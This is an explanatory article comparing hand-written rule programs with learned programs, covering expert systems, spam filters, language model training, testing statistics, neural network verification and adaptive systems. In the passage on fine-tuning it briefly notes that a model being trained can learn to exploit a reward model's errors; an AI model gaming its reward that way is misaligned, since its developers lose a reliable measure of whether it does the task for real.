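# Programs that learn from data and programs written as rules: predictability, control and oversight of software that adapts to its users

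## How does a program learned from data differ from one written as rules?

For most of the history of computing, programmers wrote a program's instructions themselves, as conditions and commands that specified what the software should do in each situation. In machine learning, developers instead collect examples of the task, choose a general form for the program with many adjustable numbers, and run a procedure that sets those numbers so that the program's outputs fit the examples. Spam filters, speech recognition, film recommendations and chatbots such as ChatGPT all depend on learned programs.

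If a payroll program written as rules deducts the wrong amount, a programmer can find the faulty line and correct it. A learned program computes its output from thousands or billions of numbers that nobody chose individually, and a wrong output usually can't be traced to any single one of them. Some learned programs also keep changing after release in response to their users, so the program a company tested in March may differ from the one its customers have in June.

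### Rules and expert systems

At its simplest, a rule-based program is a list of conditions, each with an action attached. A heating controller, for example, might have two rules, one that switches the heating on below 19 degrees and one that switches it off above 21. Anyone who reads the rules can work out what the controller will do at any temperature, including between 19 and 21 degrees, where it leaves the heating as it is.

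In the 1970s and 1980s, AI researchers tried to capture specialists' skill this way. An expert system combines if–then rules, which its builders write with experts' help, and an inference engine, a general program that works out which rules apply to a case. Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University built MYCIN, the best-known early example. It used several hundred rules to identify the bacteria behind a serious infection and recommend antibiotics. A typical rule linked a few laboratory findings about an organism, such as its shape and its reaction to a stain, to a conclusion about its identity, with a stated degree of confidence. Doctors could ask how MYCIN had reached a conclusion and see the rules it had used.

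XCON took expert systems into industry. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed the program, first called R1, for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), whose VAX computers typically had about 90 components each. According to McDermott's paper *R1*, the program took a customer's purchase order, determined which additions and substitutions would make the order consistent and complete, and drew diagrams of how the parts fitted together. DEC's manufacturing organisation used it regularly from January 1980. The experts McDermott consulted sometimes disagreed about the best configuration, and writing the rules forced them to settle their disagreements. By 1986 XCON had processed some 80,000 orders.

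XCON was hard to keep up to date. Soloway and colleagues (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that it grew to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly sixty a week. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it became harder and harder to change, and DEC created a new rule language, RIME, for writing its successor. One rule can alter the facts on which another depends, and 6,200 rules form about 19 million pairs. A DEC engineer could read any one rule, but it was much harder to predict what the whole set would do after an edit. Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues, in *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, write that early expert systems in general could not adapt quickly to new information without a lot of manual work.

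### Training, step by step

No programmer can write rules that state, pixel by pixel, what makes a photograph show a cat. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) lists image recognition and text generation among the tasks for which writing the program by hand is extremely hard or impossible. It describes neural networks as the alternative, which developers assemble from blocks of arithmetic with adjustable numbers and train on data.

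Training begins with a family of functions that share a form and differ in their parameters (or weights), the numbers inside the program that determine its output for a given input. Suppose a publisher wants to predict how many minutes a document takes to read. The family might be minutes = w × pages, where w is the only parameter and each value of w gives a different program. The developer starts with an arbitrary value, say 1, and supplies examples, such as a two-page document that took a reader six minutes.

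With w at 1 the program predicts two minutes. A loss function turns the error into a score; a common choice is the square of the difference, here (2 − 6)² = 16. Calculus gives the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss rises as w rises: 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. The slope is negative, so a larger w would lower the loss, and the training procedure moves w upward by a fraction of the slope. If that fraction is 0.1, w goes from 1 to 2.6, the prediction from 2 minutes to 5.2, and the loss from 16 to 0.64. A second round takes w to 2.92, and further rounds bring it ever closer to 3. In general form, each round applies

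w ← w − η × (slope of the loss at w)

where η is the step size. The procedure's name is gradient descent.

With thousands of examples from different readers, no single value of w fits them all, so training settles near the value with the smallest total loss. A neural network is trained through the same cycle, but it uses a far more flexible family of functions, with millions or billions of parameters that all change slightly in each round.

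The publisher can then use the program on new documents. With w at 3, it predicts 15 minutes for a five-page document, even if none of the examples had five pages. The prediction's accuracy depends on how closely the new document resembles the examples. If the examples were all novels and the publisher turns to tax law, the program will still produce a number, but it will be wrong. Researchers call this distribution shift, a difference between the data on which developers trained or tested a system and the data it receives in use.

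Developers can stop adjusting the program once training ends. A frozen system is a deployed system that carries nothing over from one use to the next, so the program stays the same however long it is in use. Bell and colleagues describe today's large general-purpose models as snapshots of the world at the time of training, because their parameters are fixed at deployment. A frozen system therefore becomes outdated as the world changes.

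As early as 1959, Arthur Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* described a program that, after 8 or 10 hours of machine play, learned to play better than the person who wrote it. Samuel, who worked at IBM, gave it the rules of the game, a sense of direction and a list of features of a position that might matter. The program had to work out whether each feature was good or bad and how much it counted. In one of his methods, according to notes in an annotated edition of the paper, two copies of the program played each other. Copy A adjusted its weights after each move while copy B kept its own fixed. If A won, B took over A's weights; if not, the procedure randomised A's weights and play resumed. Good amateurs found the resulting program "tricky but beatable", and it remained weak in openings and endings. Samuel's 1967 sequel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning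 Using the Game of Checkers. II*, reported a much stronger program that still could not outplay checkers masters.

Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997) gives the definition that most courses use. A program learns from experience E, with respect to a class of tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance at T, as measured by P, improves with E. For Samuel's program, T is playing checkers, P is the share of games won, and E is the practice games. The definition doesn't specify when E ends, so it covers both a program that learned once in a laboratory and one that is still learning from its customers.

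### One spam filter, built twice

Suppose a programmer is writing a spam filter by hand for a small firm. The programmer might begin with two rules. A message that contains the word "meeting" stays in the inbox, and any other message that contains the word "free" goes to the spam folder. "Are you free for a meeting on Tuesday?" therefore stays in the inbox. The filter's behaviour is certain and easy to state, and so are its faults, such as letting through any spam that contains "meeting".

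To learn the filter instead, the firm sorts a few thousand old messages into spam and legitimate mail and counts how many in each group contain each word. "Free" occurs in 20% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail, while "meeting" occurs in 1% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail. Those four percentages are the filter's parameters. The firm computes them in one pass through the messages, without gradient descent, but they are parameters in the same sense as w above, because changing their values changes how the same code behaves.

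Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns the percentages into a score. Assume equal priors, meaning that before anyone looks at the words a message is as likely to be spam as not. A message with "free" alone then has a spam probability of 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.02), or 91%, and one with "meeting" alone 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10), or 9%. For a message with both words the sum is

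(0.20 × 0.01) / (0.20 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.10) = 0.002 / 0.004 = 50%

"Free" is ten times as common in spam and "meeting" ten times as common in legitimate mail, so the two cancel exactly.

The 50% figure, which nobody at the firm chose directly, follows from the old mail and the programmer's assumption that words occur independently of each other within spam and within legitimate mail. The assumption is doubtful for these two words, since colleagues often ask whether someone is free for a meeting. If 1% of legitimate messages contained both words, instead of the 0.2% that independence implies, the true probability would be 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.01), or about 17%. More mail would not correct the error, because this family of functions cannot represent the pairing, though a richer family could learn it from the data.

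Distribution shift is just as easy to produce. Suppose the firm starts offering free trials, and the share of its legitimate mail that contains "free" rises from 2% to 10%. The correct score for "free" alone drops to 67%, but the frozen filter still gives 91%. The hand-written filter fails here too, because its author did not foresee free trials either. To fix it, the programmer has to think up a new rule, while the firm with the learned filter can recount, or let the filter recount by itself from each user's corrections.

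### A filter trained on one person's mail

The programmer and essayist Paul Graham tried both approaches on his own email. In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) recalls spending about six months writing software that looked for individual features of spam. Looking for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection and wrongly caught 1.2% of the legitimate mail. The last few percent of spam was hard to catch because stricter rules also caught more legitimate messages. Graham thought that, for most users, losing a real message was ten times worse than receiving a junk one.

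He then took about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones and had a program count every word in them, including headers and formatting code. For each new message, the filter picked the fifteen words whose spam probabilities were farthest from a neutral 0.5, combined those probabilities by Bayes' rule and treated the message as spam if the result exceeded 0.9. Graham reported that it missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and marked no legitimate mail as spam. The counts also revealed signs he had not thought of. The string "ff0000", the web code for bright red, was as good an indicator of spam as any pornographic term. "Lisp", the name of a programming language, appeared often in his legitimate mail and never in his spam, so it was strong evidence that a message was legitimate.

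Graham's figures come from his own mail. He wanted each user's filter to learn from that user's messages, partly so that spammers could not tune their text against a single shared filter. Because his filter learned from his mail, the results are hard to generalize to other users. One spam got through because it happened to mention Perl, Python and the name Morris, which were all frequent in his correspondence. He noted that those words would have been neutral for the average user.

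A follow-up, *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003), gives a better idea of the error rate. Over one month, an improved version of the filter let through 4 of about 1,750 spams and wrongly flagged 5 of about 7,740 legitimate messages. Graham did not trust the resulting false positive rate of 0.06% because the sample was so small. An earlier Bayesian filter by Patrick Pantel and Dekang Lin had caught only 92% of spam, with 1.16% false positives. Graham had not rerun their experiment, but he thought the main reason for the difference was probably that they had ignored message headers. They had also trained their filter on only 160 spams and 466 other messages. Both filters used the same basic method, and much of the gap in their performance plausibly came from what their designers chose to count.

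### How developers build a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write a reply, the surrounding software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

The first stage of building a language model is pretraining. Developers run the network over an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust the parameters so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is 1.39 if the network gave the right token 25% and 0.69 if it gave it 50%. No one has to label the text, since it already shows which token comes next. The resulting network continues text fluently, but it may well respond to a question with more questions, because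 lists of questions are common on the internet.

Fine-tuning turns this already trained model into an assistant by training it further on a smaller set of data. Developers show the model examples of good replies and then reward it for producing more like them. *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0* (Wang, 2025) reproduces a post in which Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, says that pretraining is for knowledge, fine-tuning is for habitual behaviour, and both change the parameters.

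According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage of training, a hand-written program can compute the reward when the answer is checkable, for instance by comparing a sum with the known result or running tests on code. Qualities such as helpfulness can't be checked this way, so developers train a separate reward model on people's preferences to score the replies. The guide recommends checkable rewards wherever the task allows, because a reward model is an approximation, and the model being trained can learn to exploit its errors. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy calls training on checkable rewards the major new stage of 2025.

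The last ingredient is the system prompt, a plain-language text, often pages long, in which the company that offers the chatbot sets out how it should behave. The software places this text ahead of the user's first message. It affects replies through the context window, which is the text the model can take into account when it produces its next output, and does not change the model's parameters. A system prompt reads like a list of rules, but an instruction not to discuss dosages only makes the model less likely to do so, by an amount that depends on training. By contrast, a line of code that deletes every reply containing the word "dosage" ensures that no such reply reaches the user.

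Karpathy (2025), in *Software Is Changing (Again)*, compares the context window to working memory and language models to film characters who wake each morning with no memory of the previous day. A chatbot can seem to learn during a conversation because its earlier replies and the user's corrections are still in the window. The next conversation starts with an empty window and the same parameters and system prompt, so the system is frozen by the definition above. Many current products are not frozen, because they add a memory that survives between conversations.

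### What people still write by hand

The most popular version of the contrast between rules and training comes from Karpathy's 2017 essay "Software 2.0". As *Wasted large language models* (2026) summarises it, Software 1.0 is code that people write, while in Software 2.0 the weights of a neural network encode the instructions. In his 2025 talk, Karpathy said that the programmer's remaining work is to adjust the data sets and then run an optimiser that creates the parameters.

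People still set parts of a learned program by hand, as Graham's filter shows. Graham chose what counted as a word, and he decided to ignore words that had occurred too seldom, score unfamiliar words at 0.4, consult fifteen words and set the threshold for spam at 0.9. To protect legitimate mail, he also counted every occurrence of a word there twice, a figure he reached by trial and error. If the small firm did the same, its 2% for "free" would become 4%, the score for "free" alone would fall from 91% to 83%, and messages that had landed in the spam folder would reach the inbox. Reading the training data would not reveal this constant, because it was typed in by hand. Another change to the code led to one of Graham's false positives. After he made the filter distinguish capitals from small letters, it caught a genuine message from Egypt because the message was written all in capitals.

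People building larger systems make the same decisions in more detail. They write the objective, which defines what counts as an error and how much worse one error is than another. They decide which data to collect and which to leave out. They write the tests and set the pass mark. A pass covers only the cases tested, and how far it extends to others is a hard question. They also write the ordinary code that fetches the model's inputs and acts on its outputs.

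In his November 2025 post *Verifiability*, Karpathy argues that this shift in the work also changes which jobs computers can take over. Hand-written software automates tasks that people can specify, while learned software automates tasks whose results they can verify. For a network to practise a task, he writes, it must be able to start again after each attempt, make a great many attempts and have each one scored automatically. Configuring a VAX was a task people could specify. Spam is easier to verify, since hardly anyone can define it but any recipient can say whether a given message is spam. The argument explains well why models have advanced so fast in mathematics and programming. It is less useful for judging whether a score is worth pursuing. Karpathy's own list of verifiable tasks includes the amount of time people spend watching videos, which software can measure exactly but which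 may have little to do with what the viewers want.

### Products that mix both

The contrast between learned programs and written rules is too sharp when applied to whole products. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) observes that the line between manually written code and learned networks is getting fuzzier. He also notes that neural networks are themselves programs, so he hopes to adapt methods for proving properties of ordinary code to them.

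Karpathy recalls that Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, began with a large amount of hand-written C++ code and some neural networks for recognising images. As the networks grew, they took over other tasks, such as combining views from different cameras and different moments, and the engineers deleted the code that had done them. Trencseni (2025), in *Karpathy*, objects that this has not happened to software in general: operating-system kernels, browsers, games and most business logic still run as conventional code. Both accounts are practitioners' judgements rather than measurements, but they are compatible. Networks have replaced rules in perception and language, where rules always worked poorly, while a bank still has good reason to compute interest with a formula.

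Learned programs now also write rules. When a coding model produces a payroll program, the output is ordinary code that does the same thing every time and that a person can read, though reading all of it is difficult. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) starts from the premise that code has become easy to produce and human review is the bottleneck. It proposes that the model supply a formal proof along with the code. A small, trusted checking program then confirms that the code meets a specification of perhaps 25 lines, and people concentrate on whether the specification matches what they intended. The guarantee applies to the finished code, so it holds regardless of what the model does next time.

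When a product combines rules with learned parts, it helps to know which part a guarantee depends on. Graham's filter could be combined with a whitelist, a hand-written rule that lets through all mail from people the user has written to before. The rule applies to every address on the list, however the learned scores change. It doesn't cover an old friend who writes from a new address, so the filter could still block that message because of its word counts.

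## What can be known in advance about how a learned program will behave?

Before releasing a program, a company wants to know how the program will behave on untested inputs. Engineers have well-established ways to predict this for software written as rules, but many of those methods fail for learned programs, even those that have stopped learning.

### From requirement to test

The heating controller with two rules is easy to check. The programmer turns its two limits, 19 and 21 degrees, into two comparisons, and a tester tries temperatures on either side of each, such as 18.9 and 19.1. The code treats every temperature below 19 the same way, so the test at 18.9 also covers 5 degrees. If a test fails, the tester can find the comparison responsible. On larger projects, engineers keep a table that links each requirement to its code and tests, so they can spot any requirement that nobody has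 tested.

When a failure would be very serious, engineers can go beyond tests and prove that the code meets its specification. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) says the main obstacle is the labour of writing long, detailed proofs. It reports that the leading language models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in their ability to do this work.

The difficulty of predicting a learned program starts with its requirements, which exist only as examples. A spam filter's requirements are a few thousand sorted messages, which don't specify what the filter should do with a message unlike any of them.

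Reading a neural network's code doesn't help predict its behaviour. The code multiplies and adds, and the same lines would run whether the network had been trained to recognise cats or tumours. No line corresponds to a particular behaviour, so there is no line to inspect when that behaviour is wrong. The code also doesn't show where the program switches from one answer to another, so a tester can't assume that the result for one input will hold for similar inputs.

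Developers therefore rely on held-out data. They set aside a random part of the examples, train the program on the rest and score it on the part they set aside. A score of 95% is good evidence that the program will be right about 95% of the time on similar data, but it does not show which inputs the program will get wrong or how well it will do on data of a different kind.

### Equal scores, different programs

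Suppose the publisher's reading-time program now receives two inputs, the number of pages and the number of words. All the publisher's documents have 500 words to a page, and readers take three minutes per page. A program that predicts three minutes per page fits every example. So does one that predicts six minutes per 1,000 words, and so do many mixtures of the two. The held-out documents have the same layout, so all these programs get a perfect score. Then the publisher switches to larger type, with 250 words to a page, and a 1,000-word document fills four pages instead of two. The first program now predicts 12 minutes for that document, while the second still predicts 6.

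D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many programs that do about equally well on held-out data. Which program it returns depends on arbitrary details, such as the random starting values of the weights. One of their examples is a simulated epidemic in which the early case numbers are enough to estimate how fast infections are growing, but not how infectious the disease is or how long people stay infectious. Two sets of parameters matched the early cases equally well but predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart.

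When a training procedure is underspecified, each new round of training can produce a different fault, whereas some flaws in the data cause the same fault in every program. For example, if doctors have drawn ink marks around the skin lesions they suspect, any program that scores well on those photographs will probably use the ink, and training it again will reproduce the fault.

To measure the effect, D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The runs differed only in the random seed, the number that determines all the random choices in training. They then gave the 50 networks stress tests, sets of inputs designed to probe a particular weakness. Some used the ordinary test photographs, heavily pixelated or blurred. Another, ObjectNet, consists of new photographs of familiar objects in unusual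 settings. They also tested 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had first learned from about 300 million images. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
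| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

On the standard test the ResNet-50 copies were almost equally accurate, but on pixelated images the spread in their accuracy was more than twenty times as large. The standard score did not reliably predict which copies would do well on the altered images, so a company that released the top scorer could easily have picked one of the worst. The spread was much smaller for changed brightness and for ObjectNet, where the copies all lost similar amounts of accuracy. BiT did better on every test, but its copies still differed far more on images with changed contrast than on ordinary photographs. Copies that were equally accurate could still give different answers, and two ResNet-50 copies typically disagreed on 16% of the standard images and 51% of the ObjectNet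 images.

The same paper found the problem in systems closer to practical use. Ten versions of a program that detects diabetic eye disease performed alike on photographs from camera types in their training data but differently on photographs from a type not in that data. The researchers also trained 100 language models to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The models' accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, but they differed widely in how much they relied on stereotypes about which jobs men and women do.

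D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result applies to one checkpoint (a saved version of a model's weights), not to the training method in general. A hospital therefore needs results for the exact file it will install. It also has to think of the right stress test, since nobody would have discovered the camera problem without trying a new camera. The largest language model in the study had 340 million parameters, and few organisations could afford to train a current commercial model fifty times. Little is known about how much such models would differ from one training run to the next.

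A small correction to a learned program can also have wide effects. Suppose a trained program uses the formula 1.5 × pages + 3 × thousands of words, and the publisher deletes the page count because a new layout has made it misleading. After retraining, the weight on words doubles to 6, although nobody changed that input. Sculley and colleagues at Google described this problem in 2015 and named it CACE, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". It applies to adding or removing an input, altering the range of its values, and changing the training settings. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, zhangruochi (2022) summarises the argument that a learned system mixes its signals, so engineers can't improve one part in isolation. One partial remedy is to keep several models separate and combine only their outputs.

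### How much a clean test run proves

Suppose a company tries a frozen program on n inputs and finds no failures. Let p be the true failure rate, the share of all real inputs on which the program fails. Each trial then succeeds with probability 1 − p, and if the trials are independent, the chance that all n succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes a clean run unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out any value of p that would give a clean run less than a 5% chance, so the upper limit is the value that solves

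(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the company can say with 95% confidence that the program fails on fewer than 1 input in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To claim a failure rate below 1 in a million with the same confidence, the company would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

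The limit is higher if some trials fail. With five failures, the 3 in the calculation becomes about 10.5. Graham had 5 false positives in about 7,740 messages, so the upper limit is 0.14%, or roughly one message in 740, about twice the rate he observed.

The calculation assumes that the program does not change during or after the trials. A frozen system meets this condition, but each update to an adaptive system produces a new program that has not been tested. The calculation also assumes that test inputs are drawn in the same way as inputs in real use. Three thousand trials without a failure on English messages don't establish a limit on the failure rate for Portuguese messages, and a spammer who searches for wording that gets through is not choosing messages at random.

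Even when both assumptions hold, the limit applies only to the average failure rate over all inputs. Suppose one input in 10,000 is of an unusual kind that always makes the program fail. The chance that 3,000 random trials include none of these inputs is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%, so the program would probably pass. The claim "fewer than 1 in 1,000" would still be true, but the program would fail every time for the people who send those inputs. A service that handles a million requests a day could fail nearly a thousand times daily and still be within the limit.

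### Proofs about networks

Formal verification of a neural network is an attempt to prove that a property holds for every input in a region, including inputs nobody has tested. The region might be all images that differ from a given photograph of a cat by at most 1/255 of the brightness range at each pixel, a change too small for people to notice. The verifier computes, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each number inside the network could take. If the lowest possible score for "cat" is above the highest possible score for every other label, the network will label every image in the region "cat".

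The computed ranges are usually too wide, because the simplest methods treat numbers that depend on each other as if they could vary separately. If part of a network computes x − x for some x between 0 and 1, the result is always 0, but the computed range is −1 to 1. The verifier can cut the range of x in half and treat each half separately, which narrows the result to between −0.5 and 0.5. Each further round of cutting improves the estimate but doubles the number of pieces. On a large network, the verifier may run out of time before it either proves the property or finds an input that violates it.

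An annual competition tests tools for verifying neural networks. In 2026 the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Researchers propose the problems with the existing tools in mind, so the 94% success rate does not apply to networks in general.

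The results are strongest for small networks whose inputs have a clear physical meaning. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has about 13,000 parameters and only five inputs, which describe the state of the aircraft, so engineers can state requirements in physical terms, much as they would for a written program. When researchers first checked its ten properties, some proofs took days and others never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each problem.

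The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters, but only 18 problems involved it, and some of those concerned changes to a single pixel. Requiring a proof also lowers a network's score. Ladner and colleagues describe an image classifier, trained to be easy to verify, that labelled 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of test images, the label was correct and a verifier could prove that small changes would not alter it.

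Language models use the transformer architecture, which is harder to verify. One of its operations, softmax, turns a list of scores into shares that add up to one, so a change in any score alters all the shares. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, found a way to compute the exact worst case for this step when each score has a known range. They tried it on small transformers that read handwritten digits, and counted how many correctly read images had a proof that a disturbance of a given size would not change the reading. On telling 0 from 1, their method raised that share from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits and the same size of disturbance, it rose from 0.1% to 1.2%. Designers cut the image-recognition transformers in the 2026 competition down to between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters.

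The competition problems closest to a chatbot involved recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, or asks for medical advice. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a separate network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. The verifier proves properties of the small network only. It can show that every list within a certain range gets the right label, but not that every phrasing of the question falls within that range.

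No tool in the competition proved anything about a model as large as those behind commercial chatbots. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi mention that, at that scale, researchers use statistical methods and monitor models during use. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) uses the mathematical theory of formal languages, which can establish what a given architecture is able to compute at all. Such results would rule out some abilities, but they would not show how a particular set of weights responds to a particular request.

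Even on a larger computer, a verifier needs a precise specification. It can check that small changes to a photograph do not change the label. It cannot check that the program recognises cats, because nobody can specify exactly what a cat looks like, which is also why nobody could write the program by hand. Most proofs about image classifiers therefore concern images close to examples that people have already labelled.

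### Reading the weights

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a network computes in terms that people can follow. For tiny networks with a single task, such as adding numbers on a clock face, they have identified the complete procedure that the weights carry out. In large language models, they look for patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see whether the output changes as expected.

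In 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied such methods to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They found, for example, that it picks out a possible rhyme before writing the line of verse that leads up to it. Such work can show that a particular mechanism contributed to a particular reply, and it can reveal shortcuts that developers would not have thought to test for. The researchers obtained a satisfying explanation for only a minority of the prompts they tried, and even then parts of the computation remained unexplained. Interpretability works on much larger models than formal verification does, but it gives only partial evidence. If researchers find no harmful mechanism, the model may still contain one that their method misses.

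### Why the same prompt can get different replies

A frozen language model is a fixed set of numbers, yet a user who sends it the same prompt twice often gets two different replies. Most of the variation is deliberate, because the software draws each token at random. An operator can remove this randomness by always taking the most probable token, but the replies from most commercial services can still differ.

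The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives an extreme case. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in the rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued in September 2025 that replies vary primarily because of changes in how busy the server is (quoted in Willison, 2025). Many engineers had assumed that the cause was the processor's parallel parts finishing their work in an unpredictable order, but the company argued that this is not the main one.

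A server saves time by processing several users' requests together as a batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the size of the batch affects how the software divides long sums into pieces, and therefore how the results are rounded. The differences are tiny, but when two candidate tokens have almost the same probability, they can change which one ranks first. Each token influences those after it, so two replies to the same prompt can differ from that point on. Users cannot know how many other people's requests were in the same batch.

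Engineers can remove this variation by rewriting the arithmetic so that it gives the same result for any batch size. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a software vendor's page about the finding, reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs before the change and the same output every time after it. It also reports that the change adds about 34% to the running time, which helps explain why an operator might not make it. Because of the variation, one safe reply to a dangerous prompt is weak evidence that later replies will be safe, so testers should repeat important tests under the conditions of real use.

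### Written programs surprise people too

People can read every line of a program and still fail to foresee what it will do. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch because its guidance software converted a velocity reading to a format too small to hold it. The engineers had taken the code from Ariane 4, whose flight path never produced such a large value. Much like a learned program under distribution shift, the software failed on an input outside the range people had checked. The DEC engineers who maintained XCON had similar trouble predicting the effect of an edit among thousands of rules.

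Even the tools that verify neural networks have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted the results in a competition between such tools that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. Agate had 955, partly because of a bug introduced at the last minute. Vibecheck, the runner-up, had none, although its developers had built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. To catch such errors, the organisers run each claimed counterexample through the network themselves, and some of the problems have known answers.

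Failures can also be easier to reproduce in a frozen model than in many large written systems, whose behaviour depends on databases and other services that change from day to day. Engineers who keep the weights, the system prompt, the full conversation and the settings can replay a failure exactly, provided the serving software gives the same result for any batch size. They can then change one word of the prompt at a time to find what caused the failure. They can also run better stress tests, invented years later, on the old checkpoint to learn how the model would have done.

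Written programs are still easier to repair than learned ones. The Ariane investigators traced the explosion to the conversion of a single number, which a programmer could correct without touching the rest of the code. To correct a learned program itself, developers have to train it further, which may alter behaviour they were happy with, and then run another 3,000 trials on the new checkpoint. It is often easier to leave the weights alone and add a written rule that catches the faulty output.

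## By what routes does deployed software keep learning from its users?

Many products keep changing between releases. An assistant may keep notes about a customer, a video feed may adjust its weights after a user watches for an evening, and a spam filter may update its word counts whenever someone moves a message out of the spam folder. Where the software stores what it has learned determines whom the change affects and how easily anyone can undo it.

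### Levels of adaptation

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts deployed systems by which part changes with experience. It defines continual learning (CL) as any automatic change in behaviour during use, and numbers its levels from 1 to 3.

| Level | What experience changes | How long the change lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | – | A spam filter with fixed percentages |
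| In context (CL1) | The text in the context window | Until the conversation ends | A chatbot without memory |
| Storage-based (CL2) | Text or files outside the model | Across conversations | An assistant that keeps notes on its user |
| Parameter-based (CL3) | The parameters | Across conversations | A spam filter that recounts after each correction |

In their notation, a system has an internal state z, which may include earlier messages, stored memories and weights. Given an input x, the system draws its output y from the probability distribution

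p(· | z, x)

The dot stands for any possible output, and the bar means "given". After each exchange, the system computes a new state from the old one, the input, the output and any feedback r from the user or the surroundings. In symbols,

z ← update(z, x, y, r)

In a frozen system, the update leaves z at its release value, so the output depends on x alone. In an adaptive system, the distribution of answers to the same question can change between Monday and Friday, or differ between customers. A frozen chatbot's replies to the same prompt also vary, but they all come from one distribution.

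By this strict standard, even a chatbot without memory adapts during a conversation, although it counts as frozen between conversations. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude a company's new releases and fine-tuning that a customer orders, because somebody decides on each of those changes.

At every level, it also matters who the system learns from and whose version changes as a result. Per-user adaptation applies what the system learned from one person only to that person, while shared adaptation applies what it learned from many people to the version everyone uses. Adaptation within a conversation naturally concerns one user. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that memory and weights can support either kind. For example, if a company's help-desk chatbot writes all its notes to a single file, one customer's complaint can change the answer the next customer gets.

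### A spam filter that learns from corrections

The small firm's spam filter can change its parameters just by counting. Suppose one user has 100 legitimate messages on record, of which 2 contain "free" and 10 contain "meeting", the same percentages as in the firm's mail as a whole. Ten newsletters that all contain "free" but not "meeting" then land in the spam folder. The user moves them to the inbox, and the filter adds them to the legitimate mail.

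The record now holds 110 legitimate messages, 12 with "free" and 10 with "meeting", so the percentages become 10.9% and 9.1%. The percentages for spam stay at 20% and 1%, and the priors stay equal. For a message with both words, the spam probability is now

(0.20 × 0.01) / (0.20 × 0.01 + 0.109 × 0.091) = 0.002 / 0.0119 ≈ 17%

Before the user rescued the newsletters, the message "Are you free for a meeting on Tuesday?" scored 50%. The only telling word it shared with them was "free". The score for a message with "free" alone drops from 91% to 65% after the rescue. If the filter uses Graham's threshold of 90%, junk mail whose only suspicious word is "free" will now reach this user's inbox. The score for "meeting" alone rises slightly, from 9% to 10%, because the ten newsletters made the word rarer in legitimate mail.

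Nobody edited the filter's code in this example. In the notation above, z is the set of word counts, x is the message, y is the folder the filter chooses and r is the user's decision to move the message.

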